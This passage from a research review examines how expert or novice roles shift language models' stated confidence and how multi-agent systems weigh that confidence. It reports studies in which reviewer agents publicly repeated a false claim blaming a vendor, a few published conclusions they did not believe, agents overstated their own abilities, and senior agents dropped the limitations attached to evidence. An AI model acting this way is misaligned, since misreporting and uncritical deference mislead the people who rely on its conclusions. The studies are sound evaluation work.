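On the general-knowledge questions, a single factor accounted for about 55% of the variance in the models' signals. One factor also stood out on the other two factual benchmarks, though less strongly. Largely the same factual questions were therefore hard across models, and the models differed mainly in how readily they answered yes. The results for mathematics and programming were less clear, and some of the data violated the method's assumptions, so Moran and Whiting treat that part as exploratory.

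Differences in confidence between models only weakly predicted differences in performance. For each pair of models, Moran and Whiting took the questions that one model said it could answer and the other said it could not, and checked whether the first model did better. They measured this with Kendall's tau, which is 0 when there is no relationship and 1 when the relationship is perfect. Tau averaged 0.037 on general knowledge and 0.025 on olympiad mathematics, and the relationship vanished among models of similar accuracy. Tau was higher on an easier mathematics benchmark, at 0.072, but apparently because reasoning models solved the problems before reporting whether they could.

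Moran and Whiting also asked some models about the same questions 20 times. In six of seven cases, the average reply of all the models predicted a model's success better than its own share of yes replies did. For Claude 3 Haiku on general knowledge, the AUROC was 0.62 using its own replies and 0.75 using all the models' replies.

If a role has the same effect as switching models, an expert role would lower the threshold but not change the ranking of questions. A researcher could check this by treating each role as a separate model. If the expert role answers yes to nearly every question that the novice role answers yes to, the tetrachoric correlation will be close to 1.

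Even a perfect correlation would not show whether a model is surer of everything or just says yes more readily. The method gives every signal the same average and spread, so the model gets the same low threshold in either case. A test of scalar invariance is meant to separate the two cases, but it requires asking about each question in several ways.

### Effort, ability and confidence

In *Beyond Confidence*, 12 models rated their effort, understanding, ability, pleasantness, self-esteem, relevance to their goals and confidence from 1 to 10 after each answer. Factor analysis largely separated the ratings of competence from those of feelings, though not for Qwen3 4B, a small reasoning model. The paper calls the ratings "invariant" to a change from numbers to words, but this appears to mean that they stayed similar, not that a factor model with equal loadings and intercepts fit the data.

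Another rating, most often effort or ability, usually predicted failure better than confidence did. Using each model's most predictive rating instead of confidence raised AUROC by an average of 7 to 10 points, depending on the type of model and the difficulty of the tasks.

This is useful for predicting errors, but it weakens the case for treating the ratings as interchangeable indicators of one latent confidence. A role could also affect different ratings for different reasons. A model playing an expert might report little effort because experts find such questions easy, whatever its confidence in the answer. Several differently worded requests for the probability of being right would be safer indicators, though the responses may not agree well in small models, since *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) found that confidence was more stable across wordings in larger ones.

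### Simulated men and women

Cipriani, Okopnyi and colleagues (2025), in *In Silico Development of Psychometric Scales*, ran formal invariance tests on questionnaires that GPT-4o mini answered in a persona. In each of four studies, the model impersonated about 300 British people. The prompt gave each person's age and gender, and in three of the studies their ethnicity. The researchers averaged the answers to three wordings of the prompt, then compared the simulated men and women. The table gives the fit index CFI as they held more parameters equal between the two groups.

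| Questionnaire | Configural | Metric | Scalar | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing climate change | 0.827 | about 0.82 | 0.640 | 0.554 |
| Computer skills | 0.954 | 0.953 | 0.932 | 0.931 |
| Shame and guilt about using AI | 0.993 | 0.995 | 0.994 | 0.996 |
| Anxiety about AI | 0.972 | 0.970 | 0.967 | 0.965 |

Metric invariance held in all four studies by the usual rule, which allows CFI to fall by up to 0.01 at each step. Scalar invariance clearly failed on climate change. On computer skills, CFI fell by 0.021, just over twice the limit, but Cipriani and colleagues count this study as support for invariance. They claim full invariance across gender in their abstract, but only the results from the two AI questionnaires support this.

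Even those two results may look better than they should. Cipriani and colleagues developed the AI questionnaires by running factor analyses on simulated answers from the same model, so they had already selected items that fit together. On climate change, the factor model fit poorly even before they constrained any parameters to be equal, which makes the metric invariance result hard to interpret.

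If the climate result is right, changing the persona's gender shifted some answers by more than a difference in the underlying attitude could explain. An expert or novice role could similarly shift answers to some requests for confidence by more than a difference in underlying confidence could explain. But the simulated people all came from one model, and Cipriani and colleagues acknowledge that treating its random variation as differences between individuals may be a "category error".

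When the simulated people were compared with real ones, scalar invariance failed for climate change and computer skills. It held for anxiety about AI and nearly held for shame and guilt, where the comparative fit index (CFI) fell by 0.011. Residual invariance failed every time.

### Digital twins and their originals

Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, gave four models people's earlier survey answers, which contain much more information than age and gender. The models then completed personality questionnaires as those people. Zhang and Ma compared each set of "digital twins" with the humans, using a version of invariance testing that treats the questionnaire as a network in which strongly correlated items form groups. An item's loading is the strength of its links to its group.

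Some models reproduced the five groups of items that the Big Five traits predict. But on the first questionnaire, no comparison between twins and humans passed the test for metric invariance. More than half the items had significantly different loadings, often because the twins' answers followed the traits more closely than the humans' did. On the second questionnaire, fewer than half the items had significantly different loadings, which Zhang and Ma class as partial metric invariance.

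Giving the models more relevant information improved their predictions of people's answers but did not produce full metric invariance. A convincing persona is therefore not evidence that its scores mean the same thing as a human's. The network tests cover only groups and loadings, so they can't show whether average scores are comparable.

Earlier models had more basic problems. In *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023) had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 answer a Big Five questionnaire as 100 different personas. None of the models' answers showed the five separate factors found in people's answers. On another questionnaire, without personas, the models tended to agree with both of two opposite statements, such as being introverted and being extraverted. On a five-point scale, this bias was 0.6 points for GPT-4 and 1.5 for the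 other two models, while the average for people was near zero.

The same bias could affect confidence. Suppose a role makes a model more agreeable, and the model gives 80% when asked how likely its answer is to be right and 50% when asked how likely it is to be wrong. The two figures add up to 130% instead of 100%. A researcher who asked only the first question would mistake agreeableness for confidence.

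Poor fit also appears in later studies. In *Delving Into the Psychology of Machines* (2025), five models answered a questionnaire about how students learn, and CFI ranged from 0.71 to 0.83. Fit can also be poor when the questionnaire is written for language models. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* used statements about the behavior of language models, such as giving unnecessary disclaimers. Its five factors reappeared almost unchanged when the researcher split the runs in half, but CFI in the strict factor model was only 0.528.

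### Question order and prompt wording

The correlations between answers can depend on the order of the questions. In *The Dual Nature of LLM Persona* (2026), Yuan had GPT-4o answer a 50-item personality questionnaire as American and Chinese-American personas. Yuan compared two kinds of information, the Big Five scores and the pattern of correlations within each completed questionnaire. When the question order varied, the usefulness of the correlation pattern dropped by 42%, compared with 21% for the trait scores. With a shared order, the pattern recovered to 84% and did better than the scores, at 76%. (These last two figures are presumably the accuracy in telling the personas apart.)

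If a researcher asks for confidence several times in one conversation and the order of the requests differs between roles, metric invariance could fail because of the order alone, since order may change the correlations that factor analysis uses. Researchers can avoid this by making each request in a separate conversation or by using the same order in every role.

Prompt wording also affects a model's answers. Schwager and colleagues used 625 equivalent prompts for each combination of persona and questionnaire item, on models of up to 14 billion parameters. On a Big Five questionnaire, switching between two equivalent prompts changed a model's answers by an average of about half a point to one point on a five-point scale. Changing the task instruction or the answer symbols, such as from 1–5 to A–E, usually had more effect than rewording the persona or the item.

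To compare these effects with the effect of the persona itself, Schwager and colleagues calculated

$$\text{artifact share} = \frac{A_1 + A_2 + A_3 + A_4}{A_1 + A_2 + A_3 + A_4 + P}$$

Here $P$ is the variation explained by switching between five personas. The four $A$ terms are the variation explained by rewording the persona, the instruction and the item, and by changing the symbols. The share was above 50% for most models and items.

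This result is less damaging than it seems, because the formula compares four artifact sources of variation with one other source, the persona. If all five explained the same amount, the artifact share would be 80%. If the persona explained twice as much as each of the others, the share would still be 67%. The persona's effect also grew with model size, and the five personas were not chosen to differ in personality.

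When every role gets the same instruction and symbols, these changes can't by themselves create a difference between roles, but they can change its size. Schwager and colleagues attribute much of the remaining variation to interactions between parts of the prompt, so an expert role might, for example, raise confidence by 15 points with one instruction and by 3 with another. Studies that use different prompts could easily disagree by more than the role effect itself.

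*Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient* (2026) found a similar problem when models rated other people. The person rated accounted for 10.5% of the variation in total scores, the choice of model for 30.0%, and differences in how format affected each model for another 15.8%.

### Consistent self-reports that don't match behavior

A persona can make a model's self-reports more consistent without making them more accurate. In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) asked 11 models about their attitudes and intentions toward specific tasks, then had them do the tasks. One task measured honesty by how models stated and revised their confidence.

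When the temperature, random seed and system prompt varied, the correlation between self-reported attitude and behavior on that task was 0.67 if both were in the same conversation and 0.53 if they were in separate ones. When the persona varied instead, across 30 personas, the correlation in separate conversations fell to 0.38.

The personas made self-reports more stable between conversations in 75% of model-task combinations, but they did not restore the overall link between self-reports and behavior in any of the nine models that lacked it in separate conversations. Kocielnik and colleagues warn that models with personas may describe themselves in distinct ways without behaving any differently.

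If a role makes a model reply consistently to every request for confidence, its replies will correlate strongly and a factor model may fit them well, but they could still be a poor guide to whether the answers are right. This is a problem for any test that uses only self-reports. For example, the scales in the questionnaire written for language models were highly reliable, with Cronbach's alpha of at least 0.93, but the average correlation between self-reports and human ratings of the models' behavior was only 0.09.

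### Does invariance matter for confidence?

Researchers disagree about whether these tests are worth running. *Scaling Law in LLM Simulated Personality* objects that human data often fail them too, citing a cross-country study in which CFI was generally below 0.90 for extraversion and openness. The paper argues that factor analysis is suited to small differences between populations that are already alike, while simulated personalities are still far from human ones. It recommends measuring whether they are getting closer, and does this by comparing how traits change with age in simulated and real populations.

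Others consider invariance essential. Sühr and colleagues argue that when a test is not invariant, either the theory of the trait is wrong or the test gives a biased measure of it. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) likewise argues that survey answers in two languages are not directly comparable without at least configural invariance. *Machine Psychometrics* (2026) calls invariance a precondition for fair comparison between AI agents or contexts.

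Factor analysis can measure progress between models even if none of them passes an invariance test. *Beyond Persona Prompting* (2026) reports that its synthetic respondents reached an average similarity of about 0.85 to the human five-factor structure, where 1 is identical. Researchers could track that number from one model to the next.

The objection about human data matters little when both roles belong to the same model. But the preference for an outside standard does apply to confidence, and correct answers are a better standard than age trends in personality. The argument for invariance applies to claims that a role makes a model more confident in its answers, but not to claims about calibration, which researchers can check against the answer key.

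Invariance tests matter more for questions with no right answers, because no answer key can show which level of confidence is justified. *Calibrated to Whom?* (2026) asked a model about cultural values under Saudi and American personas and found slightly lower confidence under the Saudi ones in some versions of the test.

Using correct answers as the standard also has weaknesses. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) found that 48% of the items in a mathematics benchmark, and 32% of those in MMLU, functioned differently in other languages than in English. An item can therefore be unusually hard in one language even after accounting for a model's overall ability. The Wharton study found that roles can also change which questions a model gets right.

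In *LLMs Struggle to Measure What Distinguishes Students of Different Proficiency Levels* (2026), models answered reading questions as students of low, medium and high ability. The high-ability persona improved accuracy by less than one percentage point, but personas typically disagreed on 23% of the answers. Of the questions that either the low-ability or high-ability persona got wrong, a median of 56.9% were missed by both. If each persona answered 700 of 1,000 questions correctly, about 82 of its 300 errors would be on questions the other got right. A researcher who has a model answer in each role therefore needs to compare its confidence with that role's own answers, even when average accuracy is the same.

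The choice of questions also affects how closely confidence appears to track performance. On general knowledge, Moran and Whiting found a correlation of 0.59 between the models' shared confidence factor and their shared performance factor. It fell to 0.23 when they dropped the questions on which nearly all the models agreed. A test full of very easy and very hard questions could make confidence look informative in every role, so a study of roles should also report results for questions of moderate difficulty.

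## Role-based agents that act on each other's confidence

A role that shifts an agent's stated confidence does harm mainly when another program uses that number, which is often the case. The program may use it to decide which answers to send to a human, which agent gets a task, or how much weight to give each agent's answer. It can then treat two equally accurate agents very differently because one plays an expert and the other a novice.

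### Thresholds, weights and corrections

In the opening section's example, a model is right 60% of the time in both roles but states 30 points more confidence as an expert than as a novice. If a program sends a human every answer with stated confidence below 70%, the expert's 100 answers all pass, and 40 wrong ones go out unchecked. The human has to review all 100 of the novice's answers, including 60 that were already right.

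A program can also combine agents by giving agent $j$, with confidence $c_j$, the weight

$$w_j = \frac{e^{\beta c_j}}{\sum_{k} e^{\beta c_k}}$$

where $\beta$ sets how strongly it favors confident agents. With $\beta = 5$, the expert's 30-point lead over one novice gives it $e^{1.5}/(e^{1.5}+1)$, or 82% of the weight. Alongside four novices it still gets 53%, so it wins even if all four agree on a different answer. (The weights only matter when the agents disagree, as they would if they were different models with the same accuracy.)

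The expert is overconfident by 28 points on average and the novice is underconfident by 2, so a developer who corrects for average overconfidence but ignores roles would subtract 13 points from every confidence score. The table compares this with corrections fitted to each role, on easy and hard questions.

| | Expert, easy | Expert, hard | Novice, easy | Novice, hard | Expert's weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
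| Accuracy | 80% | 40% | 80% | 40% | |
| Stated confidence | 95% | 81% | 65% | 51% | 82% |
| Minus 13 points in both roles | 82% | 68% | 52% | 38% | 82% |
| Minus each role's own average gap | 67% | 53% | 67% | 53% | 50% |
| Each level replaced by its accuracy in that role | 80% | 40% | 80% | 40% | 50% |

Subtracting 13 points leaves the expert 15 points overconfident on average and the novice 15 points underconfident. This does not change the weights, which depend only on differences in confidence.

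Removing each role's gap makes the two roles agree, but it also puts every confidence score below 70%, so the program sends every answer to the human. The threshold becomes useful only when each level of stated confidence is corrected separately. The program then accepts the easy answers from both roles and sends the hard ones to the human. No single rising curve fitted to both roles can do this, because the novice is right more often at 65% confidence than the expert is at 81%. The best such curve would change both scores to 60%.

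### When confident agents gain influence

Agents discussing a question can favor the confident ones without being given a formula for doing so. In *Multi-Agent Systems are Mixtures of Experts*, Bause, Niederle and colleagues (2026) had groups of five agents discuss multiple-choice questions for five rounds. The agents ran on GPT-5.4 Mini or one of two Qwen2.5 models, and in some groups system messages assigned them roles such as doctor, mathematician or careless student.

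To measure influence, the researchers used the Friedkin–Johnsen model, which social scientists developed to describe how opinions change in a group:

$$b_i(t+1) = \gamma_i s_i + (1-\gamma_i)\Bigl[\alpha_i b_i(t) + (1-\alpha_i)\sum_j w_{ij}\, b_j(t)\Bigr]$$

$b_i(t)$ is agent $i$'s belief in round $t$, expressed as a probability for each option, and $s_i$ is its initial belief, before the discussion. The stubbornness $\gamma_i$ is how strongly the agent holds to its initial belief, $\alpha_i$ is the weight it gives its current belief, and $w_{ij}$ is the weight it gives agent $j$'s belief. If the discussion settles, the group's belief is a weighted average of the initial beliefs, $\sum_j \pi_j s_j$, where $\pi_j$ is agent $j$'s influence.

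The influence weights changed from question to question, so Bause and colleagues compare the group to a mixture of experts, where a router decides how much weight each component gets for each input. In the group, the weights emerge from the discussion and depend largely on confidence. A statistical model that used the agents' confidence, competence and agreement with the group explained about 70% of the variation in influence. It was also 90% accurate at predicting whether an agent would be the most influential, though answering "no" for all five agents would be about 80% accurate.

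This study measured an agent's confidence by how concentrated its first belief was, using the same kind of entropy score as the epilepsy study. The agents didn't state this confidence or pass it on. Confident agents tended to stick to their answers, and stubborn agents became the most influential. An agent's role also helped predict its influence, which the researchers take as a sign that agents respond to how confident another agent seems. An agent in an expert role could therefore gain influence through its tone, even in a system that passes no confidence numbers.

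Following the most confident agent helps only if confidence identifies the right agent often enough. Suppose that $n$ agents each know one subject, and that questions are spread evenly over the subjects. The agent that knows the subject gives the right answer probability $p$, and the others guess, giving it $u$. With equal weights, the group gives the right answer probability $q = u + (p-u)/n$. A router that picks one agent, and picks wrongly on a share $\delta$ of the questions, has a better expected Brier score than equal weights only if

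$$\delta < \frac{(1-q)^2 - (1-p)^2}{(1-u)^2 - (1-p)^2}$$

With two agents, four options and $p = 0.9$, the limit is 31%. If a role raised one agent's confidence so much that the router always picked it, the router would be wrong 50% of the time, so equal weights would do better. With five agents, the limit is 68%, but always picking the same agent would be wrong 80% of the time, so equal weights would still do better.

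### Roles in larger networks

*Belief Coevolution in a Social Network* (Savcisens, Dies and colleagues, 2026) compared the effect of assigning roles with the effect of using different models. In each run, 48 agents judged whether a medical statement was correct, then revised their judgments over ten rounds. Some runs used a single general model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, for every agent. The others mixed it with 14 models of the same size that had further training in fields such as medicine, chemistry or mathematics. Each agent saw its neighbors' roles and how many of them agreed, disagreed or were unsure, but not how confident they were.

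The table shows the agents' answers before any discussion. Confidence is the token probability of the chosen answer.

| Agents | Accuracy | Confidence | Gap, in points | ECE, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General model, one shared role | 70% | 81% | +11 | 22 |
| General model, random roles | 64% | 83% | +19 | 19 |
| Mixed models, random roles | 60% | 72% | +12 | 12 |
| Mixed models, roles matched to training | 60% | 72% | +12 | 16 |

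Random roles nearly doubled the general model's confidence gap, mostly because accuracy fell. This is weak evidence because the first row covers only 20 answers, so each answer changes accuracy by 5 points. Matching roles to the models' training changed neither accuracy nor average confidence. The lower confidence in the last two rows therefore probably comes from the models rather than their roles.

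During the discussion, random roles made the general model's agents revise their beliefs about twice as much per round, but the agents often reversed direction. Roles had no significant effect on how far the group moved toward consensus (p = 0.066), but that comparison could hardly have shown a rise in agreement because agents with one shared role began every run in full agreement. Mixing in specialist models raised agreement by 17 to 19 points over the discussion.

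Initial confidence doesn't explain the effect of random roles on revision here. Agents with lower initial confidence revised more, so a novice role could make an agent easier to sway by lowering its confidence. But when Savcisens and colleagues adjusted for initial confidence, the effect of the roles was slightly larger.

### An agent's own role and the roles it sees

A role could affect a group in two ways. An agent's own role can change its answers and how sure it sounds, and the role it sees on another agent can change how much it trusts that agent. Savcisens and colleagues gave each label both to the agent and to its neighbors, so their results combine the two effects.

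Ma, Shukla and colleagues (2026), in *EAIR*, come closer to isolating the effect of a role that an agent sees. They simulated a company investigating a 47-minute payment outage caused by a change to its own database settings. A reporting agent wrongly blamed an outside vendor, and a reviewing agent could check up to two records before publishing its own conclusion. The reporter's claim had the same wording every time, and only the reporter's position changed. Ten models acted as reviewers, with 120 runs for each kind of reporter.

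| Reporter | Reviewer opened a relevant record | Reviewer publicly blamed the vendor |
|---|---|---|
| Vice president with power over the reviewer | 78.3% | 20.0% |
| Senior legal counsel | 92.5% | 6.7% |
| Unlabeled agent | 96.7% | 4.2% |
| Intern | 97.5% | 1.7% |

Reviewers repeated the claim that the vendor was to blame in only 2 of the 438 runs in which they opened a relevant record, but in 37 of the 42 in which they didn't. In only 3 of the 480 runs, reviewers published something they didn't believe. So the vice president seems to have discouraged checking, and reviewers who didn't check came to believe the claim.

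The vice president, however, also controlled the reviewer's staffing and performance ratings, and opening a restricted record carried a career risk for the reviewer. A further 48 runs with three models tested title and power separately. Giving the reporter this power raised the share of wrong conclusions by 25 points, while changing the title from engineer to vice president lowered it by 8. With 12 runs per condition, neither result is conclusive (p = 0.07 for power), but they suggest that the title "vice president" has little effect unless the role comes with consequences for the reviewer. The models also differed greatly. Four of the ten never blamed the vendor when the vice president did, while Grok 4.20 Reasoning blamed it in 8 of 12 runs.

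The reporter gave no confidence number, so the study doesn't show whether an agent gives more weight to a stated confidence of 80% when it comes from an expert. An experimenter could test this by sending the same answer and number under different role labels, which would measure the effect of the role an agent sees. A second test could keep the label fixed and send the numbers that the model states in each role, to measure how much the sender's own role affects the receiving agent through the confidence it states.

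Self-reported capability did matter in another of Ma and colleagues' simulations. A coordinating agent had to assign a contract review to a legal, commercial or general agent, based on each agent's description of its own ability and speed. Only the legal agent could look up the company policy needed to find the worst clause. In 149 of 240 runs, the coordinator chose one of the other two agents.

All the agents in a run used the same model but overstated their ability by different amounts, so the difference must come from their roles, instructions and tools. On a scale from 0 to 1, the commercial agent's claim exceeded its measured ability by an average of 0.148, while the general agent's was almost exactly right. Confidence was only one reason for the bad choices. The legal agent also gave a realistic estimate of several days for a job due in 12 hours. With a relaxed deadline, the coordinator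 passed over the legal agent in 6 of 30 runs, compared with 23 of 30 under the standard conditions.

### Whether a senior agent keeps the doubts of others

A well-calibrated warning doesn't help if the next agent leaves it out. *Do Senior Agents Do Their Job?* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models in senior roles that had to use material from others. In one task, the model played the chair of a parliamentary committee and wrote a report from witnesses' evidence. Some claims came with two limitations, such as a small sample or a provisional result. When the models cited these claims, they left out both limitations 47% of the time. A prompt that spelled out the chair's duties reduced this to 33%. The exact rates are uncertain because human annotators disagreed widely about what counted as a lost limitation, but the reduction held for two of the three annotators.

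Ma and colleagues found even larger losses in a simulated sales team. A finance manager gave a tentative personal opinion about a discount, and 137 of the first 146 summaries left out how tentative it was. Confidence expressed in words can disappear at the first handoff, so a number in a required field may be safer.

In another of Xie and colleagues' tasks, models decided whether to accept scientific papers. Three vague reviews argued against the decision the conference had made, and one specific review argued for it. The models followed the majority 48% of the time, or 28% when the prompt listed their duties. But models that saw only the paper disagreed with the conference's decision 31% of the time, so the reviews account for about 17 points of the 48. The list of duties also reduced how often models followed a well-argued majority, from 99% to 91%.

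These results show that a role's instructions can change how an agent uses what others tell it. But we can't conclude from them that seniority causes the failures, because neither this study nor CEO-Bench compared senior agents with agents that did the same task without a senior role.

### Asking for confidence outside the role

One remedy is to let an agent answer in its role and then ask for its confidence without the role. The program starts a new conversation with no role, gives the question and the answer in the user's message, and asks for the probability that the answer is right. If the expert and the novice gave the same answer, the model receives the same text in both cases, so any difference in its confidence is random. The developer then needs only one correction for all roles.

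This only works if the text contains no trace of the role. An explanation that begins "In my 20 years as a physicist" would reintroduce the role, so the program should pass on only the answer. But if the agent has used a search engine or private documents, the model needs that evidence to judge the answer. The program could then pass on the documents without the agent's comments.

Asking for confidence in a separate request without the role requires one more model call per answer, and the model has to process any documents again. The evidence that this would help with roles is indirect. Presenting an answer as the user's reduced overconfidence in experiments by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, but they didn't test expert or novice roles. Answer-free confidence estimation also uses a separate request, but Xu and colleagues kept the role in that request, so they still found large differences between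 roles. Leaving the role out should remove those differences, but the model may still be overconfident in every role.

A role-free request doesn't change the labels that other agents see, but a developer could replace those job titles with verified information about what each agent can do. When Ma and colleagues gave the coordinator in the contract review a list of verified capabilities, it passed over the legal agent in 16 of 30 runs instead of 23. For the outage, they added an independent check of the evidence before publication, and none of 20 new runs blamed the vendor. They tested that check on only one model, and several models had made no such errors without it.

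### Recalibrating for each role and model version

Developers can recalibrate a model's stated confidence without changing its role. They have the model answer questions with known answers in each role, compare its stated confidence with its accuracy, and fit a correction for that role. The program must then record which role produced each confidence score so that it can apply the matching correction.

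The amount of data depends on how precise the correction has to be. In the example, the difference between the expert's confidence and the outcome (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one) has a standard deviation of about 0.47. To estimate the expert's average gap to within 5 points, with 95% confidence, the developer needs

$$n = \left(\frac{1.96 \times 0.47}{0.05}\right)^2 \approx 340$$

answers. Five roles and three model versions would take about 5,100, although the same 340 questions can serve for all of them. A correction for each level of stated confidence needs more, because each level has its own error. Precision within 2.5 points needs four times as many.

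A correction can also go out of date. If a new version of the model has a gap of only +5 points as an expert, subtracting the old 28 points would make it 23 points underconfident. Rewording the role could cause the same problem. A correction that removes only the average gap will also be wrong if the mix of easy and hard questions changes.

Tests of recalibration in multi-agent systems have had mixed results. In *Learning Calibrated Confidence for Multi-Agent Collaboration*, Fan, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested ConfMAD, a method in which a separate program calibrates the agents' confidence before they exchange it. Compared with untrained agents that didn't share their confidence, ConfMAD raised accuracy from 41.5% to 46.8% on questions that required searching for evidence, but lowered it from 60.2% to 52.4% in mathematics. The two systems differ in more than calibration, so the loss may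 have another cause. The comparison didn't involve expert or novice roles, so it doesn't show whether calibrating each role separately would help.

### Training agents to communicate confidence

Fan and colleagues propose training the agents themselves. In their method, MASCAL, an "upstream" agent answers and passes its answer, evidence and confidence to a "downstream" agent, which gives the final answer. Both start from the same model, Qwen3-8B. The training works as follows:

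1. The upstream agent answers a question and writes an analysis of how reliable its answer is.
2. The system reads the agent's confidence from the scores (logits) of two tokens, H and L, as $c = 1/(1 + e^{-(z_H - z_L)})$. This is a form of token-probability confidence, although the downstream agent receives it as a number.
3. Training rewards right answers. Separately, it rewards confidence that is close to the outcome $y$, using $1 - (y - c)^2$, and a further term adjusts the number directly.
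4. The researchers then stop training the upstream agent and train the downstream agent on its reports in the same way. They give extra weight to the parts of a reply that change most when the upstream confidence is hidden, so that the agent learns to use it.

The table shows final accuracy. The downstream agent received one or two reports in the search tasks and reviewed a complete answer in the logic and mathematics tasks.

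| | Search, one report | Search, two reports | Logic | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained without passing on confidence | 47.5% | 54.8% | 73.9% | 72.9% |
| MASCAL | 59.0% | 61.5% | 76.6% | 78.7% |
| MASCAL, confidence hidden in the test | 50.0% | 55.0% | 76.3% | 77.4% |
| MASCAL, random confidence in the test | 49.3% | 54.8% | 73.9% | 73.1% |
| Downstream agent trained without the direct adjustment | 52.4% | 51.8% | 74.5% | 78.1% |

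The agents clearly used the confidence number, since making it random removed nearly all of the gain. In logic and mathematics, random confidence was much more harmful than no confidence. When the agents wrote their confidence as text instead, accuracy with one report fell to 50.0%, which matters for commercial models that don't reveal token scores.

MASCAL needs the most resources of the three remedies. It requires a model whose weights the developer can change, thousands of questions with known answers (about 12,900 for the search tasks), and eight attempts at each question in training. The agents must also write a reliability analysis for every answer.

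The agents kept the same tasks throughout, and none played an expert or a novice, so a role added after training could undo the calibration. The downstream agent searched more, or revised the answer more often, when upstream confidence was low. A novice role upstream might therefore cause needless searches, and an expert role might leave errors uncorrected.

The random numbers are a harsher test than a role would be because they destroy the ranking of the answers, which a role may preserve. A closer test would raise or lower every upstream number by 15 points and measure the change in accuracy and searches. The researchers could then give the upstream agent several wordings of expert and novice roles, and compare agents trained with and without such roles on wordings that neither had seen in training.
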